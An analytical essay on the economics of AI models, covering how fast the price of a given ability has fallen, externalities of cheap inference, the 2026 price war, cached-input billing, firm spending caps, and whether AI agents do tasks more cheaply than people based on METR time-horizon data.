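General-purpose models have undermined the 23% figure because they don't need a custom project for each task. A firm that wants a summary of its contracts can send them to a model that millions of others also use, which is close to the case where firms share one system. Thompson accepts this. In *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026), he and his colleague Damian Saccocio wrote that models sold by the token are far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system. The 23% is therefore probably much too low for work with text, though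 it may still be roughly right for jobs that need cameras, private data and a system built for one firm.

Thompson and Saccocio's argument is now mainly about reliability. In their group's newer research, experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on text tasks, and the best models produced work usable without changes about two thirds of the time. Firms have to pay people to find and fix the rest, and going from usually right to reliably right is often the most expensive step. Li and colleagues' explanation is that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest arrangement is often for AI to do most of a task and a person to finish it.

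Setting up a language model also costs money, though far less than setting up a vision system. In the earlier worked example, AI with checking and retries cost 46% of what a person charged, so the buyer saved $108 on a $200 task. If it costs $100,000 to connect the model to the firm's files and train the staff, the firm needs about 930 such tasks to break even. Free inference would raise the saving to $120 per task and lower the break-even point to about 830 tasks. A firm with only 100 such tasks would not recover the setup cost in either case.

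So even if inference were free, this argument would still hold for most ordinary work, but it would be much weaker for bulk jobs like the million old files, where inference can be most of the cost.

In June, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Acemoglu still expects AI to automate about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term and to raise productivity by about 0.55% over the next decade. His estimate rests partly on the 23% figure, and it is hard to see why that should still hold for text now that general-purpose models have removed most of the setup cost. His stronger argument is that automation raises productivity much only when the machine is significantly cheaper or better than the person, and that the cost of fitting it into a business can use up the gain. If a firm pays $95 in total for AI to do a $100 task, it has a reason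 to automate, but the economy gains only $5 and somebody loses $100 of paid work. At a total of $20, the gain would be $80. Cost therefore affects how much society benefits from AI even after firms have decided to use it.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality can make a sale harmful on balance. Suppose each use of some AI service costs the buyer 40 cents and does 50 cents of damage to other people. Someone who values a use at 60 cents will buy it and gain 20 cents, but other people will lose 50, a net loss of 30 cents. If the buyer also had to pay for the damage, the price would be 90 cents and they would not buy it.

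If the price then falls to 4 cents, the 60-cent use becomes worth having, because its full cost is down to 54 cents. But people now also buy uses that they value at 10 or 20 cents, and each of those still does 50 cents of damage. The uses that do more harm than good are always those valued at between the price and the price plus 50 cents. A price cut moves that range down to less valuable uses, and there are usually many more of those.

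If the number of uses rises from 1 million to 20 million, buyers' spending doubles from $400,000 to $800,000, while the damage rises from $500,000 to $10 million. Anyone who judged the service's importance by customer spending would miss most of its cost.

The effect of falling running costs on total harm depends on what causes the harm. If a more efficient model halves the electricity each request uses, power plant pollution rises only if the number of requests more than doubles. The harm from a fraudulent message doesn't depend on how much computing went into writing it, so each extra message adds as much harm as the last.

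Acemoglu makes a version of this argument in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, noting that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value. Sales of such algorithms add to GDP even if the people they manipulate end up worse off. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* makes a related point about the largest technology companies. It considers their growing power politically dangerous even if no monopoly results, and the prices they charge don't reflect that danger.

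Some economists would leave out harms that reach people through market prices, such as a higher electricity bill or a lower wage, because someone else usually gains what the victim loses. This offsetting gain matters for working out whether society as a whole is poorer, but much less for working out who is harmed, since the person with the lower wage doesn't receive the employer's saving.

The usual remedies for an activity that harms others are a tax equal to the damage or a legal duty to compensate the victims. Both change behavior by making the activity more expensive for the people who choose it, so a government that uses either one is relying on cost.

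If inference became free because it used almost no electricity or hardware, the damage from producing them would mostly disappear, except for what training still caused. The damage from misuse would remain and probably grow. A scammer who has to choose likely victims because each message costs 40 cents could message everybody if messages were free.

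## How fast the price of a given ability has fallen

How long a high starting price matters depends on how fast the price falls. An AI that starts out 25 times as expensive as a person, as in the earlier example, would cost the same as the person in under 11 months if its price fell 40-fold a year, and in almost three years if it fell threefold a year. Published estimates of the yearly fall span that range and go far beyond it, mostly because researchers measured different prices.

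### Pricing a fixed test score

Researchers measure the price of a given ability by choosing a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. They then fit a trend to those prices, usually on a logarithmic scale, where a constant percentage fall per year appears as a straight line.

In March 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a given level of performance had fallen on six benchmarks. One series starts from GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The prices are per million tokens and blend the input and output rates.

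| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's fitted line gives 40-fold a year because it starts at $53, above the real first price, and ends at 8 cents, below the real last one. The price hardly moved after the first 14 months. The required score was also low, since each question has four possible answers and guessing would score 25%.

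Across all the scores and benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the price fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The 900-fold figure matches the series that starts from GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. That series consists of four models released within seven months, over which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. This amounts to 900-fold a year only if the same pace continues for a full year. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

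By February 2026 Epoch AI no longer considered its 2025 estimate good evidence. The estimate used the price per token and ignored how many tokens a model needs, which matters a lot for reasoning models because they write out long chains of working before they answer. The estimate was also unusually vulnerable to contamination, because a small model trained on the test questions can reach the required score without having the ability.

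### Counting the tokens too

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the first problem by pricing the whole test. (One of them is Neil Thompson, who also worked on the computer vision study.) They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for that model, with prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and then fitted

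ln(P) = a + b × ln(S/(1 − S)) + c × t,

where P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the share of questions the model got right and t is time in years. The term with S adjusts for ability. It treats the step from 90% to 95% as almost four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%, which is sensible because the last few questions are usually the hardest. The number of interest is c. If c is −2.3, the price of a given score falls tenfold a year, because e^2.3 is about 10, and if c is −1.6 it falls fivefold.

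The price of a given ability fell by an estimated 5- to 10-fold a year. That estimate leaves out models that were never the best deal, and including them makes the fall smaller by almost a factor of two. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, is based on only 21 prices and is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all.

The rate also depended heavily on the score. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This is probably because the first model to reach a new score is large and nobody has yet tried to reach that score cheaply, so the easy savings come early. If so, no single ability will keep getting cheaper at 31-fold a year. But the pattern supports the argument that whatever is too expensive today will soon be affordable, since the abilities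 that are expensive today are the new ones, whose prices fall fastest.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked at the cost of running the benchmarks, regardless of score. That cost stayed flat or rose over the period, and for some models a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, and much of the progress on difficult tests came from using these more expensive models.

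The main example in Epoch AI's rough estimate from February 2026 is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. That is almost nine times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

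A more recent comparison shows that a model with a lower token price can cost more per task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, compared two Anthropic models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software change is good enough for a real project to accept. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2. But Opus at its highest effort setting cost an average of $12.82 per task, almost twice the $6.72 that Fable cost at a lower setting for nearly the same score. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored worse than at the setting below.

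So the most defensible estimate is that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year for the kind of work in benchmarks. Roodman's estimate of 13-fold is not far above that. The agreement between Gundlach and colleagues' estimate and Epoch AI's is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the data in *The Price of Progress* came from Epoch AI.

### The price of the best models

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, got a very different answer by sorting models into price classes and fitting a constant rate of decline to each. Economy models cost under $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models up to $5, and flagship models more than that. The price halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. For flagships the halving time was 3.59 years, but the fitted trend explained only 3% of the variation in prices, so there was barely a trend.

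These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones, because they track price classes rather than levels of ability. When an equally good $4 model replaces a $30 one, the price of that ability has fallen sevenfold, but Du's flagship class only loses a member. The flagship figure describes what a buyer pays to stay near the top, and it fits what has happened since. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and Fable 5.2 cost $8 in November 2026, a fall of only about 1.4-fold a year.

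| Source | What it priced | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to October 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Reaching a fixed score | Mostly 2025 | Very roughly 5- to 10-fold |
| Du, economy class | Tokens in a fixed price class | 2020 to early 2026 | 1.9-fold |
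| Du, flagship class | Tokens in a fixed price class | 2020 to early 2026 | 1.2-fold |

Du attributed the slow fall in prices at the top to a premium for reasoning models, which averaged 31.5 times the price of other models. That average is not very reliable, because it comes from four quarterly figures that range from 0.5 to 83. The low figure is more interesting. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du concluded that the premium reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning so cheaply if it were expensive to provide. This is plausible, but it assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit at that price.

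### The price war of 2026

From June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other every few weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the dates and prices up to the end of September. The November rows come from Franzen and OpenAI's price list. Prices are per million tokens. Cached input is text the model has already processed in an earlier call.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
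|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5 | $30 | $0.50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1 | $6 | $0.10 |
| July 24 | Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary price | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $50 | $1 |
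| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |

Prices fell most steeply for the cheaper models. Luna's input price fell tenfold in under three months, while the prices of Fable and Astra, the most expensive models on the list, fell by 20%.

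If Woolf's judgement is right, the price of a fixed ability fell faster than either of those list prices suggests. He considers GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 26 days earlier at five times the price. He also rates Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1, which was three weeks older and cost two and a half times as much. These are one developer's impressions from using the models. The companies' own comparisons also suggest a fast fall, though the companies have an interest in reporting one. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), Luna after its price cut performed about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, which would be a 17-fold fall in a year.

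Competition had a lot to do with the timing. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to cheap Chinese open-weight models, which put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify charging more. DeepSeek had released one in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Woolf notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have compared poorly with another DeepSeek model. Programmers can also switch models easily, often by changing one setting.

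Some of the low prices were introductory offers. Anthropic made Sonnet 5's launch price permanent, but OpenAI's discount on GPT-5.6 Sol ran only until November 30. Google planned to double the price of Gemini 4 Argon on December 1, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20, according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). Prices also depend on speed. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for the "Ultrafast" version of GPT-6.2 Astra and plans to charge six times from March 2027. A study that tracks the cheapest option would record none of these increases as long as something equally good was still available for less.

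### What cached input does to a bill

The fall in cached-input prices probably mattered more to people who use agents than any other change in the table. When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for every token. A provider can store these results and reuse them when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and normally 10% of the input price to reuse it. For Fable 5.1, it cut the reuse price to 2.5% of the input price, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens.

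In the earlier example of a 50-call agent job, the input costs $25.50 without a cache. With one, storing the 100,000 new tokens costs $1.25, and reusing the 2.45 million repeated ones costs $2.45 at Fable 5's rates. If the model also writes 20,000 tokens for $1, the total bill is $4.70. Fable 5.1's lower rate for reuse reduces it to $2.86.

| Job | Bill with Fable 5 | Bill with Fable 5.1 | Saving |
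|---|---|---|---|
| One request: 100,000 tokens in, 20,000 out | $2.00 | $2.00 | None |
| Agent, 50 calls | $4.70 | $2.86 | 39% |
| Agent, 500 calls | $272.00 | $84.88 | 69% |

In the 50-call job, cached input is 95% of the tokens but only 52% of the bill, because a stored or written token costs far more than a reused one. The 75% cut in the price of reuse therefore lowers the bill by 75% of 52%, or 39%. Woolf put the saving at 70% to 75%, on the grounds that cached input makes up 96% to 99% of an agent's token use. The saving comes close to that figure in a job of 500 calls, where cached input reaches 92% of the bill.

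Correctly calculated estimates of what the cut saved can therefore range from nothing to almost 75%, depending on how long the job runs, how much the model writes and how often the stored text expires before the next call. An agent that summarizes its history as it goes, to keep it short, would save less.

### What firms actually pay

List prices don't reflect which models customers choose. Ramp, a company that handles other companies' spending, calculates the average price American businesses pay per million tokens across all the models they use. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that this price had fallen 41% from its March peak, from $1.15 to $0.68. Customers paid an average of $0.48 for OpenAI's models and $0.90 for Anthropic's.

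These figures are far below the list price of any leading model, probably in large part because of caching. The 50-call job would cost $1.39 on Opus 5.5, or about 54 cents per million tokens, although the list price is $4 per million for input and $20 per million for output.

A 41% fall in about half a year is roughly a threefold fall per year, which is slower than the estimates for a fixed ability. But Ramp's index doesn't hold ability fixed, and this affects it in two opposite ways. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that the fall came partly from price cuts and partly from customers moving to cheaper, simpler models. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and some companies now steer staff away from them by default. This switching lowers the index even if no price changes. At the same time, models at every price were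 getting better, which the index doesn't measure. The index alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

Woolf cites similar data from Vercel, a company whose service passes developers' requests to many different models. The cost per token on that service had fallen by October to 43% of its April level, although total spending had gone up.

Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. If those models forced prices down, it was mostly because customers could have switched to them or because Chinese companies were in a price war with each other, and only slightly because the models took American customers.

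### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from models that need less computing per token. Developers can train small models to imitate large ones, or build a model so that only part of it runs for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Du counts this as an 18-fold reduction in computing.

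More efficient serving gets more output from each chip. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a process led by people, rewrote some of the software that runs it and cut the cost of serving it by 20%. It also says that Sol's experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that chips had been idle because of unnecessary memory traffic and poorly arranged data. Sol found calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel.

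Models also now finish tasks in fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 reason much more briefly than Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

Studies disagree about how much of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their price near the cost of running them. After adjusting for the falling price of computing hardware, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Du attributes almost none of the fall to chips and nearly all of it to innovation. But Du's method counts whatever the other factors fail to explain as innovation, which could include price cuts that companies made by accepting lower profits. In 2026,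 at least, cheaper hardware is unlikely to explain the fall, because the rent for AI chips was rising.

### Whether prices follow costs

A company can lower its price because its costs have fallen or because it is willing to earn less. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, limits how much the second reason can explain. OpenAI spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue delivering its service in 2025, so its gross margin was about 43%. Giving up that whole margin would have lowered its prices by a factor of 1.75, and it could do that only once. Price declines of 5- to 10-fold every year must therefore come mostly from lower costs, unless margins used to be enormous.

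A single price cut may not reflect an equal fall in cost. If OpenAI's two efficiency gains were separate and applied to Luna as well as to Sol, they would have reduced the cost of a token by about 30%, but Luna's price fell by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Without other savings, OpenAI would avoid a loss at the new price only if a million input tokens had cost it at most 29 cents before those gains. So either the old margin was above 70%, or costs also fell for other reasons, or OpenAI now sells Luna at a loss. OpenAI attributes the cut to years of improvements in how it builds and serves models, but that doesn't establish which explanation is right.

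Gundlach and colleagues found signs of both reasons. Prices fell slightly faster for closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can sell, than for open-weight models. At middling scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while that of open-weight models did not, and the researchers suspect competition was the cause. But open-weight prices also fell quickly, and companies that host open-weight models have little profit margin to cut.

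Anthropic still charged well above its running costs after the summer's price cuts. In the third quarter of 2026, all its computing, including research, cost about 58 cents per dollar of revenue, so serving customers cost less than that. The quarter ended eight days after Opus 5.5 came out and well before the November price cuts, so the margin may have shrunk since.

Prices probably also cover some of the cost of development. Among 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price, so a model that cost ten times as much to train sold for about 2.7 times as much. With so few models, the result is borderline. Models that cost more to train are also usually larger and more expensive to run, which could explain their higher prices just as well.

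Subscriptions complicate this because the fee is flat. At Fable 5.2's list prices the 50-call job costs $2.29, so nine of them cost more than a $20 monthly fee. If serving the job costs Anthropic 57% of the list price, as OpenAI's accounts would suggest, it starts to lose money on a subscriber's sixteenth job of the month. A subscriber who ran one such job every working day would cost about $27 a month to serve, if the plan's limits allowed it. Light users, who pay the same $20, offset some of this, but there is little evidence on how much, so it is hard to say whether subscriptions as a whole are subsidized.

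When OpenAI cut its list prices in July, it kept subscription fees and limits the same but made each use of Luna or Terra count less toward those limits, so subscribers got more use for the same fee. A company could reverse this just as quietly by tightening the limits, and neither change would appear in the trend studies, which follow metered prices.

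## Whether AI does a task for less than a person

The price of a given ability can fall every year without AI becoming cheaper than a person, because the newest models take on longer jobs and use more tokens on each one. The relevant number for adoption is the cost ratio, which is the AI's cost as a share of the person's. Estimates of this ratio from the same data range from about 1% to almost 300%.

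Most of the argument relies on software tasks that METR uses to test AI agents. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of two hours, so it completed about half of the tasks that take a software engineer two hours. Over the seven years to late 2025, the horizon of the best models grew from a few seconds to a few hours.

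### Ord's hourly rates

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examined what that growth had cost. He defined a model's hourly cost as the price of having it do a task exactly as long as its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human working hours. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $10 to run on a two-hour task, its rate is $5 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

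METR could not simply give Ord the costs. It runs each model until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes far past that point, so its total spending is a poor guide to what a result had to cost. Ord instead used METR's chart of time horizon against spending per task, published with its evaluation of GPT-5. For this chart, METR counted every run that had not finished within a given budget as a failure at that budget. The line for people is almost straight, since their pay rises in step with their hours, while the lines for AI agents climb and then flatten.

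Both axes are logarithmic, so a constant hourly rate, at which a task twice as long costs twice as much, appears as a straight line with a slope of one. Lines for lower rates lie further to the left. For each model, Ord found the leftmost of these lines that touches the model's curve. He called the point of contact the "sweet spot" because the model's hourly rate is lowest there. Beyond it, a task 10% longer costs over 10% more.

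Ord also marked a "saturation point", where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, extending a model's horizon by 1% takes 10% more money. Ord admits that the tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but he wanted a point close to where METR takes its headline figures.

On the chart, a human engineer costs at least $120 an hour. At their lowest hourly rates, the AI agents ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The rates rose steeply as Ord moved along the curves.

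| Model | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its limit of 1.5 hours |

The GPT-5 row works out to about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs roughly 25 times as much. On a task at the limit of its ability, o3 would cost $525, compared with $180 for an engineer, and would fail half the time.

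Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, practical use will fall further behind METR's trend, because tasks at each new horizon will be too expensive when a model first reaches it.

Ord noted that OpenAI's reasoning models looked oddly expensive beside those from Anthropic and xAI, and that METR's page suggested it had estimated their prices from those of o1, an older and very expensive model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower, and warned against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. If the right price for GPT-5 was a quarter of the estimate, its two-hour rate was $30. Another METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest,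 though longer horizons still went with more tokens.

### The same data, run by run

In 2026 one of Ord's critics analyzed METR's public records of individual runs. For each model, the critic selected the tasks it had completed that were about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its horizon. The critic then estimated the token cost of each run and divided it by the human cost of the same task in METR's data. The median ratio for the leading models was roughly 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

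Ord's figures differ from 3% mostly because he used the budget a model needs to reach a given time horizon, rather than the cost of the tasks it completes at that length. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, about 1% of an engineer's pay at Ord's rate. On a chart like METR's, however, GPT-5 reaches a horizon in that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. A time horizon is a point on a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so successes on four-hour tasks raise it, and the budget must be large enough to cover them.

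Suppose a model does one-hour tasks for $1 and four-hour tasks for $10. With a limit of $1 per task, it completes only the one-hour tasks, and its horizon is one hour. With a limit of $10, it also completes some four-hour tasks, and the fitted horizon rises to 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $10 by 1.6 to get $6.25 an hour. But the one-hour tasks cost $1 an hour and the four-hour tasks cost $2.50 an hour, so no task costs that much.

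The critic calculated that this method overstates the typical hourly cost of a successful task by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much, it is also hard to read a trend off Ord's chart.

Ord's numbers still matter to a firm that wants all of GPT-5's horizon. It must be willing to spend the larger sum on some jobs, and the last part of a model's horizon costs far more than the first. But most jobs finish well below the limit, and the firm pays only for the tokens they use. The critic's figure, if correct, is therefore more useful to a firm deciding whether to adopt AI.

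### What a spending cap does

The critic also asked how fast horizons would have grown if spending had been capped at a small fraction of a person's pay. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing under the cap. To estimate that chance, the critic fitted one curve to the chance of success and another to the chance that a success costs less than the cap, then multiplied them.

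For example, suppose a model succeeds on 70% of half-hour tasks, and 80% of those successes are under the cap. It then succeeds under the cap on 56% of half-hour tasks. If it succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks, with the same 80% under the cap, that figure drops to 44%. Its affordable horizon is then between half an hour and an hour, while its ordinary horizon is a little over an hour.

With no cap, the horizon doubled about every three months. With caps of a quarter, an eighth and 1/32 of human cost, the doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months. So if a cap halves the horizon, a firm reaches the uncapped horizon about three months later. The critic concluded that automation should arrive roughly when METR's trend predicts, since cost adds no further obstacle.

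The stricter caps rule out some models altogether and leave a shorter list from which to estimate a trend.

### Where the 3% figure is weak

The 3% figure covers only successful attempts, but a buyer also pays for failed ones. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure for every success. If both cost the same, the cost per success is 6% of human pay. If failures run five times as long as successes, it is 18%. The critic repeated the calculation with failures included, and the medians rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models.

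Expensive runs can also have little effect on a median. If nine jobs out of ten cost 3% of a person's pay and the tenth costs as much as the person, the median is 3% but the average, which determines the total bill, is almost 13%. The critic reported that average hourly costs were also far below Ord's, which reduces this concern.

Models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. That would make 3% too low for ordinary work, but it would affect the trend much less, because every model in the comparison succeeds about half the time at its own horizon. The critic also checked tasks that models complete 80% of the time, where there is less room for such selection, and again found costs well below a person's and no upward trend.

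The assumption about token prices is more worrying. METR's data include only the total number of tokens for most runs. The critic assumed that half were input and half were output, and used the average of the two prices. In a long agent job, almost all the tokens are earlier text that the model rereads, which is billed at a steep discount.

The 50-call job from earlier cost $4.70 on Fable 5, whose input and output prices average $30 per million tokens. The critic's method would price that job at $77, about 16 times too high, if the token count includes every rereading, and at $3.60, slightly too low, if it includes only new text. Counting only new text would price the 500-call job at $36, when it actually costs $272. This underestimate would grow with the length of the job, which could make a rising cost ratio look flat.

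The critic checked the assumption against a few runs for which METR had recorded the exact cost and found it reasonable. A sixteenfold error is therefore unlikely, but so few runs can't rule out a smaller error that grows with task length. An independent repeat with full billing records would show whether such an error exists.

METR's agents had no reason to economize, so a firm that cared about cost could probably have got the same results for less. Other critics of METR object that the human hours for most of the longer tasks are estimates, because nobody timed people doing them. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the newest models are getting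 harder to measure.

### Larger jobs or more computing

Ryan Greenblatt's distinction between models that do larger jobs and models that use more computing relative to a person's pay explains what the critic's flat line means. In a post for Redwood Research, he drew a chart with cost as a fraction of human cost on the horizontal axis and time horizon on the vertical axis. If a new model raises the curve, it does longer tasks at the same cost ratio, and developers can repeat that gain indefinitely. If it reaches a longer horizon only at a higher cost ratio, it uses up some of the gap between its cost and a person's.

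His curves used invented data, and he only suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind. The critic's results support him. He allowed for exceptions, such as the methods behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more on computing relative to the cost of human work.

He also expected that in work that is easy to check, developers might double the horizon by using eight times as much computing. The cost of paying a person for the task only doubles, so the AI's cost as a share of the person's quadruples each time. Starting from 3%, it would rise to 12%, then 48%, then 192%. A developer could lengthen the horizon less than sixfold before the AI cost more than the person. At one doubling every three months, that is about seven or eight months of ordinary progress. Extra spending can therefore make an ability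 arrive sooner, but it cannot sustain the trend for long by itself.

Newer models also seem to be better mainly because they can do tasks that older ones can't. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, quotes research by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that each generation's gains came mainly from greater reach and reliability and less from efficiency. This fits Epoch AI's objection that Ord looked only at models that were state of the art at release, before the same abilities became cheaper.

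### When the agent stops being the better deal

AI agents can be much cheaper than people when the budget is small and more expensive when it is large. METR found an example in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

In July METR (2026) reported on agents it had set to improve on an already fast version. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500, so $10,000 of human work would gain about 4%. The agents' runs cost up to about $10,000 each. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus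 4.8 about 1.5%.

The best agent in this test had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, meaning that a lab would have got more from the agent on a smaller budget and more from people on a larger one. Running the agent a second time doesn't double its gain because, according to METR, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them.

Renting chips for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free inference would have saved at most 30% on those runs. The comparison is also biased against the agents, because METR charged them for their experiments but counted only labor for the humans. METR thought a more frugal setup would cost much less but would not change the expenditure horizon dramatically. The project's maintainer judged that about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to include.

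Much better models have since overtaken the ones METR tested, and The Decoder pointed out that METR had not tested even the strongest models of that month. METR also did not test people working with agents, which is how most labs use them. The general pattern probably holds more widely than the specific numbers. The cost ratio between a model and a person on a given job depends on how much more improvement the buyer wants after the easy gains, so no single ratio describes it.

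### Companies and their bills

If AI did software work for 3% of a person's pay, employers should want their staff to use as much of it as possible. At first some encouraged this. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Companies began to cut back after the bills came in. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting what staff could use, and Amazon had scrapped its ranking. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) puts Uber's limit at $1,500 per employee per month, set soon after a senior executive said the productivity gains were not clear enough to match the cost.

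Landymore also cites Ramp's finding that the heaviest users of AI among its customers spend around $7,500 per employee per month, and a case of one employee who spent over $150,000 in a month. By comparison, a working month of 167 hours costs $20,000 at Ord's $120 an hour.

| AI spending per person per month | Share of a $20,000 month | Hours it has to save to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $200, a consultant's typical example | 1% | 1.7 |
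| $1,500, Uber's limit | 7.5% | 12.5 |
| $7,500, Ramp's heaviest users | 37.5% | 62.5 |
| $150,000, one employee | 750% | 1,250 |

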